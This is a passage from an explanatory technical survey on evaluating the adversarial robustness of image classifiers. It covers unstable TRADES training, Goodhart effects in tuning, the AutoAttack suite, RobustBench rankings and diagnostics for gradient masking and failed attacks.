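As a remedy, they try to cause such an update deliberately. After each epoch, they compute FOSC, a measure of how far an attack was from completing its search. If FOSC exceeds a threshold, they add random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also never keep a checkpoint whose FOSC is above the threshold. The table gives averages over several seeds, and the third row uses the same seeds as the second.

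| Runs | Unaltered images | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Overestimation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% | 4.31 |
| Unstable | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% | 14.71 |
| Unstable seeds with the remedy | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% | 4.51 |
| Modified training attack | 50.26% | 24.22% | 19.98% | 4.24 |

With the remedy, the unstable seeds produced models that were practically as robust as the regular ones. It is less clear which half of the remedy was responsible. Rejecting checkpoints with a high FOSC might have been enough on its own for a run that was healthy until epoch 102, but Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

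Adversarial weight perturbation, a general method for smoothing the loss by disturbing the weights during training, made all ten runs unstable at β = 3, up from seven without it. Average accuracy was 31.80% under PGD-10 and 16.23% under AutoAttack. Compared with a regular run, the method would appear to add more than seven points under PGD-10, but it actually loses almost four under AutoAttack.

### When a higher score means less robustness

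If robustness and the gap vary independently, as in the best-of-twenty calculation, a higher score under the tuning attack always means higher expected robustness. They don't vary independently in the TRADES runs, because instability both lowers F and raises G.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse what happens when the two parts are related. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.) For normal distributions, their result implies that each extra point of W among the top-scoring settings comes with an expected change in F of

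(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of F, b is the variance of G, and c is their covariance, which is negative if the gap tends to be larger for less robust settings. The denominator is the variance of W, which is always positive, so the sign depends on a + c. If the gap grows by less than one point on average for each point of robustness lost, a + c is positive and choosing by W still helps. If it grows by more than one point, a + c is negative and the highest score tends to belong to a less robust setting.

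Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which rules out the negative case for normal distributions. They find it in a second example, where very large errors are fairly common and occur mostly when the goal is low. Selecting for ever higher scores in that example drives the goal down to its minimum.

In Gowal's comparison on CIFAR-10 alone, a + c is positive but small. If the parts were independent and had the same spreads, choosing among six settings would lose about 0.6 points on average. The actual loss was 3.97 points, partly because the ranking was close and the choice was unlucky, and partly because the gap tended to be larger for the less robust models. With the extra images, a + c is close to zero, so a developer could learn almost nothing about robustness from the PGD-40 score.

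Average robustness is 7.2 points lower in unstable TRADES runs than in regular ones, while the gap is 10.4 points larger, or about 1.45 points for each point of robustness lost. Choosing between these runs by PGD-10 is therefore worse than choosing at random.

A developer can make the same mistake when tuning β. Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 three times with each value of β, this time lowering the learning rate during training, as most researchers do.

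| β | Unstable runs | Unaltered images | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 62.73% | 28.80% | 4.82% |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 58.60% | 28.49% | 22.86% |
| 6 | 0 of 3 | 55.72% | 29.40% | 24.40% |

β = 6 correctly ranks first on average PGD-10 score, so the selection loss is zero for a developer who averages the runs and considers only robustness. But under PGD-10, β = 1 is only 0.6 points less robust than β = 6, and its ordinary accuracy is seven points higher. A developer who chose β = 1 for that accuracy would lose 19.6 points of robustness under AutoAttack.

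Averaging over runs also matters here. The PGD-10 scores had a standard deviation of 1.79 points with β = 1, compared with 0.26 with β = 6. Given these spreads and only three runs per setting, the highest of the nine scores must have come from a run with β = 1. A developer who kept the single run with the highest score, as many do, would have chosen a model with about 5% robust accuracy.

### How more trials can make the choice worse

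If the gaps are normally distributed and do not depend on robustness, trying more settings always raises the winner's expected robustness. In the last row of the best-of-twenty table, for example, the winner's lead in robustness is 0.84 points, compared with 0.25 with only two settings.

Rare, large gaps change this. Suppose that one TRADES run in ten is unstable, as Li and colleagues observed with β = 6 and a batch size of 128, and that an unstable run always has a higher PGD-10 score than a regular one. Suppose each kind of run has the average robustness measured for that kind with β = 3. A developer who trains several times with different seeds and keeps the run with the highest PGD-10 score can expect the following results.

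| Runs trained | Chance that the chosen run is unstable | Expected accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 19% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 41% | 17.2% |
| 20 | 88% | 13.8% |

Gowal's group trained every setting twice and kept the better run, which protects against an unlucky seed when gaps are similar. Here, doing so would almost double the chance of ending up with a masked model.

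*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a more general version of this contrast. It assumes, as in the best-of-twenty calculation, that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed, the measure becomes a less useful guide among the top scores, but only slowly. If large errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows, and more common than equally large differences in the goal, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores, and stricter selection then does harm.

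Errors in their model have no upper limit, so their proof does not apply directly to robust accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%. But a developer who tries 20 settings faces a similar problem if most gaps are close to five points and a few are close to 15. The setting with the highest score will probably be one of those few, so the developer cannot detect the problem from the typical gap.

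## What makes an attack strong enough for the final test?

Tuning with a weak attack can favour models that the attack often fails to fool, so the final attack must be able to succeed on those models. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that tend to fail on different models. They fixed every setting in advance because many developers had overestimated their defences by running PGD with a poor step size or loss. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

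### A step size that adapts

Two of the four attacks use AutoPGD. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and the best size varies from network to network. AutoPGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 that is 16 units per colour value, enough to carry a value from one end of its allowed range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, it reviews the step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves it in either of two cases:

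- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The last review left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

For example, 19 steps separate the reviews at steps 22 and 41. If 14 of them raised the loss, the step size drops from 16 to 8, but if 15 did, it stays at 16 unless the second case applies. After halving the step size, AutoPGD continues from the picture with the highest loss so far. It explores the whole allowed range with large early steps, then refines the best picture with smaller ones.

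Croce and Hein compared AutoPGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving each attack the same number of steps. Using the cross-entropy loss, AutoPGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The exceptions were mainly networks with masked gradients, on which PGD did best with the largest step size. Croce and Hein suggest that such large steps act as a kind of random search, which helps when the gradients are misleading.

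On average, AutoPGD reduced robust accuracy only slightly more than the best single version of PGD, to 54.00% compared with 54.84%. Replacing the cross-entropy loss reduced it much further, to 48.53%.

### A loss that keeps its gradient

Write z_i for the raw score of class i, p_i for its probability, and y for the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

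∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i

where the sum covers the wrong classes. As p_y approaches 1, every p_i in the sum approaches 0, so the whole gradient shrinks towards zero.

A network can reach this state without becoming any more robust, because multiplying all its raw scores by a constant makes it more confident but never changes a label. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, cancels the constant (logits are raw scores):

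DLR = − (z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The table shows both losses for an invented picture with three classes, of which the first is correct.

| Raw scores | Probability of correct class | p_y − 1 | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 86.7% | −0.133 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100 | practically 100% | 0 after rounding | −0.5 |

In the second row, the largest wrong probability is about 10 to the power of −87, too small for the number format that most networks use. The computer stores it as zero, so the gradient disappears. Croce and Hein showed this on the over-confident CIFAR-10 model that had kept 79.67% accuracy under AutoPGD with cross-entropy. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant alone made ordinary PGD far more effective.

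AutoAttack runs AutoPGD once with cross-entropy and nine times with the DLR loss, each time targeting a different one of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. For a target class t, the numerator of the DLR loss becomes z_y − z_t, and the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores replaces the third-highest in the denominator. Without that change, a target in third place would make the fraction always equal 1, so its gradient would be zero. Targeting specific classes can make the attack much stronger. On one CIFAR-10 defence, AutoPGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 48.41% when it accepted any wrong class, and to 35.93% when it targeted nine classes.

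Even a good attack loss works poorly on some networks. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching between cross-entropy and the DLR loss within a run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.39 points on average.

### The smallest change, and random squares

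PGD accepts any adversarial example within the budget. FAB, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest change that makes the label wrong:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

The attack succeeds if the change it finds fits within the budget. The label switches from y to another class t where their raw scores are equal, and FAB treats this boundary as flat near the current picture. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the distance to it is then roughly

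(z_y − z_t) / (sum of the absolute values in ∇z_y − ∇z_t)

Suppose the correct class's raw score leads by 3, and moving every colour value by one unit in the best direction shrinks the lead by 0.5. The boundary is then about six units away. FAB moves to the estimated boundary while staying close to the original picture, then makes a new estimate. Once the label is wrong, FAB moves back towards the original to find a smaller change. Multiplying all the raw scores by 100 would not affect the estimate, because the lead and its gradient would grow by the same factor.

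Square, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues describe in *Square Attack* (2019), is a random search that needs only the model's output scores, not its gradients. The attack picks a square region at a random position and shifts its colour values to the edge of the budget. It keeps the change only if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the search goes on, and AutoAttack allows 5,000 tries per image.

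Square is also useful on networks without known gradient masking. Croce and Hein tested nine MNIST networks, and Square was the strongest of the four attacks on eight and tied for strongest on the ninth.

### Why the worst result counts

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them breaks it, because each attack alone gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The table shows how much their results can differ on CIFAR-10 defences.

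| Defence | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry's group) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| A new training loss, without adversarial training | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularisation, which shapes the network's gradients | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all, whose output changes in jumps | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

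FAB broke none of the images that k-winners-take-all had classified correctly. AutoPGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks across all the networks in the study. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network, whereas each of the others was at least 58 points behind on at least one.

### How far published scores fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, excluding defences that use randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure. The median drop was 3.9 points, but 13 models dropped by more than 10 points and eight by more than 30. The remaining model had 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack, while its designers had reported 52.81% using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. That is up to 36,000 steps per image, far more than AutoAttack takes.

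AutoAttack also changed the ranking. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at the standard budget of 8/255, the two highest published scores were 68.7% and 66.9%. AutoAttack reduced them to 36.45% and 26.93%, which put those models 17th and 22nd. The best model under AutoAttack had 59.53%, so anyone who chose the model with the highest published score would have lost 23 points of robust accuracy. Some published scores came from only a subset of the images, which may explain a few of the smaller drops but not losses of this size.

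### Models without strong masking

AutoAttack's extra strength matters much less on a model whose gradients are informative. The largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data had 58.22% robust accuracy under PGD-40. A copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from about 2024, published by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, lists the network's accuracy as 57.20% under AutoAttack and 57.14% once MultiTargeted is added. Out of 10,000 test images, AutoAttack therefore fooled the network on about 100 more than PGD-40 did, and adding MultiTargeted fooled it on only six more.

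MultiTargeted and AutoAttack also give nearly the same results on two older networks. Gowal and colleagues had used MultiTargeted to reduce the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network to 44.03% and that of the original TRADES network to 53.07%. AutoAttack gave 44.04% and 53.08%, a difference of one image in each case. This suggests that a longer search of the same kind would find few additional adversarial examples, although both attacks rely heavily on gradients and could miss the same ones.

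The ablation study by Melis and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On all three of their robust networks, adding FAB and Square to the two AutoPGD attacks broke at most two more images in 1,000. Using random starting points or averaging gradients over several computations changed AutoAttack's final result on these networks by at most 0.2 points. Square made a large difference on their network with obfuscated gradients, but the targeted AutoPGD runs mattered just as much, breaking an extra 11% of images.

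Some researchers run a shorter version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, and its scores are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. That gap is small when comparing ordinary robust models, but it would matter if a paper claimed to beat the record by 0.3 points.

A long run of plain PGD may also be enough to rank such models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under PGD-100 and AutoAttack for robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench, at a budget of 4/255. For 11 of them, with PGD-100 accuracy between 42% and 56%, accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. Only one of the 55 pairs changes order and one is tied, so Kendall's tau is 0.95. The same network comes first under both attacks. But these networks were already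 on a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, so severe gradient masking is less likely among them than among a developer's untested candidates.

### Defences that need a different test

Randomness in a defence is a problem for AutoAttack's standard version, because a picture that fools the defence once may fail the next time. FAB is especially unsuitable because it stops at or just beyond the decision boundary, where a slight change in the network can restore the correct label. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein dropped FAB, averaged 20 gradients at each AutoPGD step, and made Square average the loss over 20 passes before accepting a change. They also used cross-entropy, which keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the label has changed. Accuracy under this version was lower than the original papers reported in all nine tests, and more than 10 points lower in seven.

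Defences that run an optimisation loop before classifying a picture are difficult to attack for another reason. Defense-GAN, for example, first searches for a similar digit. An attacker who wants an exact gradient has to compute it through every step of that search, and the usual approximations may point in a poor direction.

Purification by a diffusion model combines both difficulties. The defence adds random noise to a picture, then uses a generative model to remove the noise over many steps, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. Many evaluations computed the gradient through these steps incorrectly and tested each picture on only one random run. Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* that Kassis and colleagues (2025) corrected both errors and found that the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence purified each picture several times and took a majority vote.

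Croce and colleagues exclude most of these cases from RobustBench. A defence must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time, and contain no optimisation loop. They argue that defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, except for some with a mathematical proof of robustness. The restriction makes the ranking more reliable, but the developer of an excluded defence still has to find a suitable test.

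### Attacks built for one defence

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues asked for adaptive attacks, and by 2020 many developers were trying to provide them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13 defences that came from leading conferences and whose designers had attempted adaptive attacks. They circumvented all 13. Asking designers for an adaptive attack is therefore not enough, because they may adapt it to the wrong part of the defence or stop once it appears to fail.

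An effective adaptive attack can be simple. One CIFAR-10 defence on the leaderboard adds a neural ODE block, which passes the network's internal values through a differential equation, to an existing robust network. Under AutoAttack, the original network's accuracy was 66.58% and the modified network's was 71.28%, an apparent gain of 4.7 points. But when evaluators used AutoPGD to make adversarial examples on the original network and added them to the test, the modified network's accuracy fell to 64.20%. The block had made adversarial examples harder to find without making the network more robust.

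More random search was enough to expose much of the weakness in the k-winners-take-all defence. Thirty restarts of Square and one of AutoPGD reduced its accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. On another network with the same defence, an adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

Designing an attack by hand for a particular defence takes experts a lot of time. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) automates part of this work. It describes a program that searches for a combination of reusable parts that works well against a given defence. The parts include loss functions, attack settings and changes to the network that restore its gradients. In tests on 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten, and did about as well or better on the rest. It can only combine parts that its designers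 supplied, so a person may still have to devise a new part for a new kind of defence.

AI agents that read a defence's code and write their own attack could remove that limit. Carlini and colleagues (2025) found, according to Talluri, that the best agent broke 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of defences in real research code. Language models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

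Strength also depends on whether the attacker has to evade detection. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong" because a simple detector that analyses a picture's frequencies catches almost all of its adversarial examples. This objection is reasonable if the attacker doesn't know about the detector. But AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detection, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

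### When everyone develops against the same attack

If developers use AutoAttack scores to choose between ideas, AutoAttack becomes a tuning attack and is no longer an independent check. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this risk of over-adaptation. To address it, RobustBench accepts adaptive evaluations from anyone, because they want the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved on each model. They do not require an adaptive attack for every entry, because adaptive attacks take a lot of time and are hard to compare.

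The extra evaluations change which CIFAR-10 model ranks first on the leaderboard. In Bunzel's comparison, the top model under AutoAttack is a MeanSparse network with 75.28%. RobustBench's model table gives the same network 73.10%, second to a network by Bartoldson and colleagues with 73.71%. Choosing by AutoAttack alone would therefore mean choosing the model with the lower known bound on robust accuracy.

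MeanSparse is added to a trained network and replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. Its designers reported that it raised the AutoAttack score of an earlier record holder from 71.07% to 72.08%. RobustBench now lists the MeanSparse version of that network at 68.94%, about two points below the original. The replacement also removes the gradient for those values, much as rounding does, so gradient masking may explain why AutoAttack overestimated the modified network's robustness.

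Large corrections to AutoAttack scores are rare among the listed models. In Carlini's copy of the leaderboard, 14 of the 95 CIFAR-10 models have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack score. For 11 of them, MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy by at most 0.13 points. Another lost 0.37 points in an adaptive test by its own designers. The other two, the network with the neural ODE block and k-winners-take-all, lost 7.08 and 11.10 points. RobustBench had marked both of their AutoAttack results as potentially unreliable.

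The two figures are the same for the other 81 models, but that is weak evidence that AutoAttack found nearly every adversarial example. The best known accuracy can only fall if somebody tries another attack, and the leaderboard doesn't record unsuccessful attempts. For example, RobustBench lists 71.59% in both columns for its third-placed network. Several experts may have tried other attacks on that network and failed to lower the figure, or nobody may have tried.

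## How can one tell that an attack has failed?

When an attack finds no harmful change, either the model is robust or the search failed, and the evaluator sees the same correct label in both cases. To tell which happened, evaluators compare the attack's result with one that a good attack should be able to match, or they examine how the search went.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five patterns that suggest masked gradients. Each would be impossible, or at least very unlikely, if the main attack worked well.

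One sign that an iterative attack such as PGD has failed is that a one-step attack such as FGSM does better. The image FGSM produces lies within the region PGD searches, so PGD should do at least as well. If PGD fools the model on fewer images, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

Another sign of failure is that an attack without gradients does better than one with them. An attacker who knows the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so the extra knowledge should never hurt. Li and colleagues used this sign to detect the masked TRADES runs, by comparing PGD with Square. RobustBench automatically flags a model if Square breaks more images than AutoAttack's gradient-based parts. The sign shows that the gradient attack can be improved, but not by how much. It doesn't mean that the defence is worthless, since Square also did best on most of Croce and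 Hein's MNIST networks.

A third warning sign is that an attack fails on some images even with unlimited distortion. The attacker could simply replace the horse with a photograph of a deer, so accuracy should be 0%. Carlini and colleagues point out that a budget of half the colour range is enough for a useful check, because it lets the attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey. The classifier gives that grey picture a single label, which is right for only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images.

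If random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, that is a sign the attack has failed. Random sampling succeeds only where adversarial examples are common, and a gradient search should find those easily. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points per image. Carlini and colleagues consider about a hundred images enough for this check.

A final sign of failure is that a larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success. Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, and it normally falls a lot. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a ballot-reading network on which AutoPGD's success did not rise steadily with the budget. On two other networks, the attack's gradients were exactly zero. The models were often so confident that rounding errors destroyed the gradient, and a modified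 DLR loss solved the problem.

The scores below are invented. They show what an evaluator might see for one CIFAR-10 model.

| Attack (invented scores) | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 63% |
| PGD-40 | 8/255 | 58% |
| Square | 8/255 | 43% |
| 100,000 random changes per image | 8/255 | 86% |
| PGD-40 | 16/255 | 37% |
| PGD-40 | unlimited | 14% |

PGD beats FGSM, and its success grows with the budget. If it also broke every image that random sampling broke, three signs of a failed attack are absent, but two are present. Square broke at least 15% of the test images (58 − 43) that PGD had not, and PGD failed on 14% of images even with an unlimited budget. True robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 43%, and possibly much lower. Because PGD gets stuck on some images however large the budget, the evaluator should try a different loss, or look for a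 component that blocks the gradient, before adding more steps.

Carlini and colleagues advise making these comparisons image by image, because averages can hide images that only one attack breaks.

### How far did the search get?

An evaluator can also check a single search without running a second attack. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) for this purpose. For an original image x₀ and the attacked image xₖ after k steps,

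FOSC(xₖ) = max over allowed x of (x − xₖ) · ∇L(xₖ) = ε · ‖∇L(xₖ)‖₁ − (xₖ − x₀) · ∇L(xₖ)

Here ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient were constant. The table gives FOSC for the three colour values from the earlier PGD example, before the step, with a budget of 8.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
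|---|---|---|---|
| Change so far | +7 | −3 | +1 |
| Gradient | +0.40 | −0.02 | −1.30 |
| Best allowed change | +8 | −8 | −8 |
| Distance left | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Possible rise in loss | 0.40 | 0.10 | 11.70 |

FOSC is the sum of the last row, 12.20. The formula gives the same result, 8 × 1.72 − 1.56 = 12.20. Nearly all of it comes from the third value, which is on the wrong side of the original. If the attack reached +8, −8 and −8 and the gradient kept its signs, FOSC would be zero.

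A high FOSC value means that the attack has not finished its search, either because it needs more steps or perhaps because the gradient keeps changing direction and the steps undo one another. Wang and colleagues sorted images that PGD-10 had produced against a CIFAR-10 network into 20 groups by FOSC and found that the network was less accurate on groups with lower values. In the unstable TRADES run that Li and colleagues tracked, FOSC rose sharply while accuracy under PGD-10 hardly moved, so FOSC revealed a problem that the tuning attack's score did not.

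A low value is much less informative, because FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero. The classifier that rounds colour values to the nearest 10 would therefore have a perfect FOSC, although an adversarial example exists. FOSC also depends on the scale of the loss (doubling the loss doubles FOSC), so no single threshold suits every model. Talluri uses the name "FOSC" for a different quantity, the average size of the gradient, which does not measure how far an attack has got.

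### More steps and more restarts

A simpler check is to plot robust accuracy against the number of attack steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend adding steps until the curve levels off, then doubling them to see whether accuracy falls further. They write that with perturbations limited to 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps of one unit, but some evaluations have needed a million. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports that going from 20 steps to 100 sharply reduced the accuracy of a network trained with logit pairing, and a longer attack reduced it to 0.6%.

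Accuracy can level off as an attack takes more steps but still fall as the number of restarts grows. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 57.4% robust accuracy. Accuracy was 57.2% under a 100-step attack without restarts, but 52.9% under 100 steps with 1,000 restarts. The last figure comes from only 1,000 images, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

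Restart curves can also look flat too early. If one random start in 1,000 leads to an adversarial example, ten restarts find one about 1% of the time and 1,000 restarts about 63% of the time. An evaluator who stopped at ten would see almost no change.

A poor step size or loss can keep both curves flat. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) tested a CIFAR-10 model trained with logit squeezing, a penalty on large raw scores, and found that accuracy levelled off at nine restarts. It also reports that accuracy declined under an unbounded attack, which it treats as evidence against obfuscated gradients. But *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) had already reduced the accuracy of a logit-squeezed MNIST model from 70.6% to 5.0% with larger steps, more steps and more restarts. The MNIST result doesn't prove that the CIFAR-10 figure was wrong, because the models differ,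 but it does show that levelling off over restarts is weak evidence if the evaluator has tried only one step size.

Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on how many steps they run. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared two gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that one was stronger up to about 200 steps and the other from 400.

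### A defence that passes all five signs

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not catch every case of masking, and Carlini and colleagues describe their own longer checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. Researchers nevertheless began to treat a defence with none of the five signs as free of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and presents a counterexample.

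Their counterexample is parametric noise injection (PNI), which adds fresh random noise to a network's weights or internal values each time it classifies a picture. The strength of the noise is learned during training. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without PNI, and attacked it with PGD-10 and five restarts. They then repeated the attack on the noisy networks, averaging the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise at each step. The table shows some of their results at a budget of 4/255.

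| Network | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-10 with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | not needed |
| PNI, one noise strength per layer | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| PNI, one noise strength per weight | 79.76% | 72.42% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

Noise with one strength per layer appeared to add almost ten points of accuracy under ordinary PGD-10, but when the attack averaged its gradients, the noisy network was more than six points worse than the network without noise. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 combinations of noise type, budget and network, including a transformer on all 1,000 classes. In all 16, PNI raised accuracy under ordinary PGD-10 and lowered it under the averaged attack. A developer who chose among the ResNet-50 versions by their accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 would pick the one with a separate noise strength for each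 weight, and lose 2.9 points compared with using no noise.

The noisy networks are still fairly robust because they also had adversarial training, but masking explains PNI's apparent gain over that training. Popovic and colleagues rely on PNI's designers for the claim that it passes the tests for all five signs, and did not repeat those tests on their own networks. Their results confirm that PGD beats FGSM but don't cover the other four signs.

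Such a defence could pass because noise makes each gradient less accurate without making it useless, so PGD still beats FGSM and still gains from a larger budget. Noise also hampers attacks that don't use gradients. Carlini and colleagues named randomised models as the most common kind on which such attacks fail. If noise weakens both kinds of attack, comparing them will not reveal the problem.

Researchers still use the signs. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, sensibly ran a gradient-free attack to look for masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026) reports that adversarial images made on other models barely affected an object detector, while white-box attacks did affect it, and calls this inconsistent with obfuscated gradients. But adversarial images often transfer poorly for other reasons, and the study did not run query attacks or the complete AutoAttack.

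### Indicators that point to a cause

The five signs can show that something is wrong without showing what to fix. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) therefore links six measurements to specific remedies.

| What the evaluator measures | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the gradient of the component responsible |
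| Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient |
| The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless picture | Keep the best picture found |
| The last ten steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| The picture fools a substitute model but not the complete defence | Attack the complete defence |
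| An attack with no budget limit fails | Change the loss |

An attack that finds an adversarial image but then returns a harmless one contains a programming error. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

They tested the indicators on seven defences whose original evaluations had overestimated robustness, using 100 images for each. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. Applying the remedies reduced accuracy from between 32% and 95% to at most 9%. For one defence, running PGD for 100 steps instead of 10 was enough to reduce accuracy from 48% to 0%. None of the indicators flagged the evaluation of an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy or an adversarially trained one with 48%.

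The unlimited attack gave less clear results on six other published models. AutoPGD failed on all ten images for one model and on two to five of ten for each of the others. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. They seem right about the model on which all ten attacks failed, because its accuracy at 8/255 was 90%, far above the best score on the leaderboard. But the other five came from RobustBench, where later attacks have lowered most models' scores by little or nothing. An attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search effectively within eight units of it, so failing this test is a reason to investigate but only weak evidence that the reported score is wrong.

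Other diagnostics test the gradient directly. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the slope that the gradient predicts in a random direction v with a measured slope,

( L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ) / 2η

where η is a small distance. The two nearly agreed for the defence it tested. This shows that the computed gradient is correct at the image, but not that it is useful a few units away. For the rounding classifier, both slopes would be zero and agree perfectly. *DRIFT* also checks the gradient's size, which would catch that case.

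*Keep It Real* (2025) replaced the gradient of a compression-based defence with random noise. The attack gave similar results with the noise, so the real gradient had contributed almost nothing, which suggests gradient masking.

### Planting an adversarial example

Most checks are hard to interpret because nobody knows whether an adversarial example exists within the budget. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, remove this uncertainty by changing the model so that one must exist. For each test image, they take the following steps:

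1. They make random pictures well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit.
2. They keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to put the inner pictures in one class and the outer pictures in another.
3. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every outer picture is an adversarial example for the original image. Otherwise they skip the image.
4. They run the defence's original attack on the new classifier, and a random search with about as many tries.

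The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. The attack must also do much better than the random search, because otherwise the test was too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations had all been too weak, and it flagged 11. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, and nobody had broken it before. The attack used to evaluate it found the planted examples on only 4% of images, a score of 0.04. Zimmermann and colleagues then found that the evaluation code had let the batch normalisation keep changing during the attack. They fixed this and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

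In one of the two weak evaluations that passed, the attack tried to move each picture away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test missed this error because the new two-class model makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, random search succeeded on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

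An attack can also fail the test and still be strong enough to break the defence, as four of the improved attacks did. Passing shows only that the attack can find the planted examples, which may be easier to find than those of the original model.

### Watching every step

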